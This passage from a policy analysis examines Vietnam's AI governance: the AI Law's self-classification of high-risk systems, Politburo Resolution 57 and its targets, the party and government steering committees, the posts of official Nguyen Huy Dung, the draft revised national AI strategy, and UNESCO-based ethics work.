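The case for a law of this kind has three premises: the harm AI does depends on how people use it, the state can sort those uses in advance, and the state can trust whoever assigns a system to a class. If all three are true, strict duties for a few uses will protect the public almost as well as strict duties for everything, at a much lower cost.

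Risk depends partly on how a model is used. The same model is fairly harmless when it answers questions about a bank's opening hours and much less so when it approves loans. But some dangers come from the model itself, and every product built on it inherits them, which is why the EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The AI Law has no counterpart to the industry bill's class for high-impact systems. It addresses these dangers indirectly, and mostly after the damage has happened. The scale of a system's impact is a criterion for classifying it, developers must respond to serious incidents, and a deployer that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the developer.

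The second premise is weaker. Two-thirds of the list's entries concern transport and none concern diagnosis or hiring, which is unlikely to reflect how the dangers of AI are distributed. This may be because some ministries had prepared more entries than others, though no document confirms this. A published list does let companies check whether they are covered instead of guessing what "significant harm" means. Industry also had a chance to comment, and the software association BSA (2026) sent MST its views on the draft list and the draft decree in February.

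Under the law, the Prime Minister can amend the list to correct omissions without going back to the National Assembly, and the authorities can suspend an unlisted system after a serious incident. These powers work only if the Government hears about problems early, but it does not require notification of low-risk systems.

That makes the third premise important, because the provider assigns the class and saves money by choosing a low one. Providers are legally responsible for classifying their systems accurately and honestly. If the authorities find a false declaration during an inspection, they can require the provider to reclassify the system, or they can suspend it. The list also leaves companies less room to argue about what is high-risk. But the authorities inspect low-risk systems only after an incident or complaint, or when they see a safety need, so a company that wrongly picks the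 low class may go unnoticed for years.

The list's phrase about meaningful human review is a weak point. A bank whose software decides on loans could have an employee click "approve" on each loan and claim that a person makes the decision. Whether the bank then avoids the high-risk duties depends on how closely inspectors examine what the employee does and whether the fines cost more than compliance.

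## Resolution 57, the national AI strategy and international AI ethics

Nguyen Huy Dung had already left MIC for Thai Nguyen when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, adopted Resolution 57 on 22 December 2024. His later jobs on the committees that carry out the resolution are his clearest documented connection to AI policy since leaving MIC.

### What Resolution 57 orders

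In the resolution, the Politburo (Bộ Chính trị, 2024) says that Vietnam's progress in technology is too slow. It blames inadequate laws, a shortage of highly skilled workers, patchy digital infrastructure and a failure to master core technologies. It wants legal reform to come first, and tells lawmakers to drop the attitude that the state should ban whatever it cannot manage.

| Target | By 2030 | By 2045 |
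|---|---|---|
| Digital economy as a share of GDP | At least 30% | At least 50% |
| Vietnamese digital technology companies on a par with those of advanced countries | At least 5 | At least 10 |
| Additional world-leading technology organisations or companies based, researching or producing in Vietnam | At least 3 | At least 5 |
| International rank | Top 3 in Southeast Asia for AI research and development; top 50 in the world for digital competitiveness and e-government | Top 30 in the world for innovation and digital transformation |

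The resolution does not define the digital economy, but it requires at least 70 per cent of it to come from the use of digital technology in particular industries and fields. It also calls for more "smart production" in areas such as farming, trade and healthcare. Whether the digital economy reaches 30 per cent of Vietnam's GDP will therefore depend partly on how much statisticians count from activities such as supermarkets' online sales.

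Other targets are easier to check. Research and development spending should reach 2 per cent of GDP by 2030, with more than 60 per cent of it from outside the state. The state should spend at least 3 per cent of its annual budget on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. Use of online public services by people and businesses should exceed 80 per cent. MIC put the share of procedures completed online in 2023 at 38.3 per cent, although the two measures may not match exactly.

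The resolution presents AI as something for Vietnam to build and use. The Politburo wants a planned investment fund for strategic industries to favour AI, among other fields, and it wants specialised AI schools and wide use of AI in important sectors. It does not call for rules on AI systems. The parts about safety deal with cybersecurity, data protection, online fraud and the "negative effects" of digital technology on society in general.

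The instructions in Resolution 57 most relevant to regulation are lenient. The state should let companies test new technology under supervision and exempt them from liability if a test causes economic damage for reasons outside their control. The regulatory sandbox in the April 2025 draft of the digital technology industry law had similar terms.

### How a party resolution binds ministries and lawmakers

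Resolution 57 is not a statute, and a regulator could not fine a company for breaking it. It binds party organisations and party members. Since party members run every ministry and hold nearly all the seats in the National Assembly, this is enough to direct the state, in roughly four steps:

1. The Politburo gives orders to the party bodies inside the state. Bộ Chính trị told the party group in the National Assembly to lead a review of the laws on technology, and the party committee in the Government to prepare an action programme.
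2. The Government turns the programme into an official act of its own, which ministries have to follow. It issued an updated version as its Resolution 71 on 1 April 2025.
3. Ministries write the bills and decisions that the programme calls for, and the Assembly votes on the bills. The Politburo wanted this work largely finished within 2025.
4. The party checks the results. Its central office reports to the Politburo every six months, and officials' annual appraisals take account of what their agencies have achieved.

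The party's steering committee can also direct party organisations to take "strict action" against members who delay or obstruct the work, according to VGP's *Central Steering Committee for Science and Technology Development, Innovation and Digital Transformation* (2025). A minister who disagrees with the programme can argue about the details of a bill but would risk punishment by letting it stall.

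The Government submitted the industry bill, including its AI chapter, three months before the Politburo adopted the resolution, so the dates don't support crediting the resolution with that bill. It is more likely to have prompted the AI Law, which MST drafted in 2025 and the Assembly passed three weeks before the end of the year. But the resolution never mentions a separate law on AI, so it explains the law's speed better than its content.

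### The party and government steering committees

The resolution created the party's Central Steering Committee, with General Secretary To Lam as its head. The committee proposes policies to the Politburo, reviews laws and procedures that get in the way, and supervises party bodies. Its first members, in January 2025, were senior figures with other full-time jobs, including the Prime Minister and Nguyen Manh Hung, then minister at MIC.

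The committee's leadership changed twice in 2026. Tran reported that in the first reshuffle To Lam stayed as head, Vu Hai Quan, the new Minister of Science and Technology, joined, and Nguyen Manh Hung left. On 30 July the Politburo made Prime Minister Le Minh Hung head of the committee. To Lam said the change reflected a shift in the focus of the work and was more than a reassignment of duties, according to Tuoi Tre's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng làm Trưởng Ban Chỉ đạo Trung ương* (2026). With the head of government in charge, the committee will probably focus more on carrying out policies and less on announcing them.

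The Government has its own committee, which Le Minh Hung also heads. It advises him on questions that cross ministries, comments on draft strategies and programmes, and presses ministries and provinces to meet their targets. Its members serve alongside their main jobs, according to the news site VnExpress. The Ministry of Public Security is its standing agency and handles its routine business, according to the ministry's *Efforts to accelerate scientific and technological development, innovation, digital transformation* (2026). So although MST leads on AI under the AI Law, the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, has a strong position in coordinating technology policy as a whole. Its minister, Luong Tam Quang, is also the standing deputy head of the party committee.

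### What Nguyen Huy Dung's posts involve

Before May 2026 Nguyen Huy Dung worked full-time for the party committee. Khanh Phuong (2026), in *New Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism appointed*, calls him a "Specialized Member", which is probably another translation of the same Vietnamese title. His job would have differed from that of a minister on the committee, who attends meetings and then returns to running a ministry. A full-time member presumably does the committee's work between meetings, but no public description of Dung's duties is known.

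His start date is also unknown. If he joined in mid-2025, he was working for the party's main technology committee while MST was writing the AI Law, but if he joined in early 2026, the Assembly had already passed the law.

He had left the party committee by 30 July 2026. The Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026) lists the committee's 31 members, who include his new superior, Culture Minister Lam Thi Phuong Thanh, but not him.

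Both his current posts are in the Government's structure. He joined its committee on 9 June 2026 and, as a member, helps advise the Prime Minister. He is also deputy head of the committee's support team, which is probably the more hands-on post. According to Báo Chính phủ's *Bổ sung thành viên Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ về phát triển KHCN* (2026), the team forecasts major technology trends, assesses their effects on Vietnam, and critiques the technical content of large programmes when the Prime Minister asks. It can approach ministries, provinces and companies on its own initiative and request their data, but it cannot issue rules. In early June 2026 the head of the team was Nguyen Van Long, a deputy minister of public security.

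AI clearly falls within this remit, although the notice on the team's tasks does not mention it by name. Nguyen Huy Dung joined three weeks before Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the list of high-risk AI systems, so the team could have commented on a late draft, but no document shows that it did. There are no known statements or work by Nguyen Huy Dung from either committee. His positions give him access to AI policy and show that the party and the Prime Minister wanted his technical knowledge, but they do not show what he thinks about AI policy.

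### The national AI strategy and its revision

Vietnam's Prime Minister issued a national AI strategy in January 2021, well before the country had an AI law. The strategy aimed to put Vietnam among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the top 50 in the world in AI research, development and use by 2030. Later accounts often give the regional goal as the top three, which matches Resolution 57.

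In May 2025 a draft revision proposed by MST was in circulation. The draft, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), carries the name of Pham Minh Chinh, then Prime Minister, but has no decision number. It aimed for the top three in ASEAN and the top 50 in the world in government readiness to use AI. That goal is narrower than being good at AI research, and easier for a government to reach by its own efforts.

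The draft's main aim was to spread AI throughout society. By 2030, every public employee would use a virtual assistant, every hospital would use AI in diagnosis and treatment, and a million businesses would have adopted it. AI would sort 90 per cent of the opinions people submit on digital platforms and pass them to the right authority. It would also help monitor the entire population's health. The draft called for respect for human rights and personal data but set no targets for either.

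Some of the targets look out of reach. The draft called for more than 50,000 AI experts and engineers by 2030, while Truong (2025), in *Viet Nam shapes AI ethics in line with UNESCO standards*, put the number of highly qualified AI professionals at 5,000 to 7,000. Even if the two figures use different definitions, Vietnam would need several times as many people in five years. Another target, that 100 per cent of AI applications should be effective and solve real problems, cannot be measured as written.

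The draft's plans for infrastructure were more concrete, though it gave no total cost. The state would build three high-performance computing centres with at least 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI, and rent out capacity at reasonable prices to researchers, start-ups and public agencies. From 2026, Vietnam would stop developing data centres that could not meet the technical standards for AI.

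On regulation, it called for ethical guidelines for each field, technical standards, and detailed rules on who supervises AI systems. The AI Law has since dealt with supervision more fully than the draft did.

It is unclear whether the Prime Minister ever signed the revision. In late October 2025, an assessment of Vietnam's AI readiness still recommended updating the strategy, which suggests he had not signed it by then, though the assessors may have finished writing some months earlier.

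### AI under Vietnamese control

Both Resolution 57 and the draft strategy treat technological independence as a goal to reach in stages. The draft proposed that the state commission Vietnamese companies to build a large language model for Vietnamese and a platform for training models. As a starting point, the resolution calls for special arrangements to buy technological secrets and to study and copy advanced foreign technology.

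The goal had not been met by November 2026. On 12 November, in a report to the National Assembly on how the Government was carrying out Resolution 57, Ho Quoc Dung said that Vietnam must have AI of its own. According to Tạ, the Government had chosen 20 major national problems to solve and 30 strategic technology products to develop, and was moving from checks before an activity starts to checks afterwards. The AI Law takes the same approach by letting providers classify their own systems.

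Independence in AI can mean several things. A company can adapt a foreign open-source model to Vietnamese and run it on its own computers, where no foreign supplier could switch it off. VietNamNet (2025) reported that Nguyen Manh Hung presented open-source AI in October 2025 as a chance for smaller countries to master the technology. But the company would still rely on the foreign developer for the next version of the model and on foreign chipmakers for hardware. GreenNode, part of the Vietnamese technology group VNG, launched a Bangkok-based AI cloud service in 2024 in partnership with the American chipmaker NVIDIA. A fully Vietnamese system would cost far more, and the resolution and the draft strategy leave open how much independence is worth paying for.

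### UNESCO's recommendation and Vietnam's ethics framework

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 with the support of all 193 member states. It recommends that governments ensure AI is transparent, accountable and consistent with human rights. Because it is not a treaty, it creates no duties for companies, and each government decides which parts to turn into law.

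On 27 October 2025 Vietnam launched an assessment of how ready it was to apply the recommendation. Truong reported that the assessors found a strong foundation and pointed to the AI chapter of the industry law and to a new law on personal data. They also found that the rules had mostly not been put into practice. Vietnam had no central body to coordinate AI policy, few binding ways to enforce ethical principles, and hardly any data in the languages of ethnic minorities. Nobody had assessed how much energy the country's AI systems used or how much electronic waste they produced.

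The AI Law, which the Assembly passed six weeks later, partly addresses their points about enforcement and coordination. The shortage of minority-language data is harder to fix by legislation. It affects safety as well as fairness, because a hospital chatbot that misinterprets Hmong could give a patient dangerous advice.

Vietnam added a national AI ethics framework in 2026. No known source connects Nguyen Huy Dung with the framework or with the UNESCO assessment.

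### International forums and the Digital Weeks

Resolution 57 directs the state to help write international rules for new technologies. Vietnam's main venue for this is its International Digital Week, an annual event that MST organises with a host province. The 2025 event took place in Ninh Binh and Hanoi on 27–29 October. Its roughly 800 delegates included ministers from ASEAN countries, representatives of partners such as the United States, South Korea and Australia, and officials from the United Nations and the World Bank. Ministers held a round table on AI governance on the first day, and a separate forum covered digital cooperation with the European Union.

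Nguyen Manh Hung told the delegates that AI had to develop in a "narrow corridor" between chaos and control. He wanted a strong state to protect human values and an open society to encourage creativity and debate. The image is attractive, but it leaves the state to decide how much room AI has to develop.

VietNamNet quoted UNESCO's representative at the event as saying that Vietnam ranked 26th in the world, apparently for AI in general. According to Truong, the rank is for the number of scientific publications on AI, in which Vietnam had risen from 134th place in a decade. The rise is an achievement for Vietnam's universities, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the country's AI products or regulation.

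The 2026 Digital Week took place in Quang Ninh, a coastal province in northern Vietnam. Vu Hai Quan, who was the minister by then, said AI was changing how economies grow, how governments serve people and how countries compete and cooperate. He said it also brought new risks and gaps, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Ba cam kết phát triển AI* (2026).

Nguyen Huy Dung is not known to have taken part in either event.
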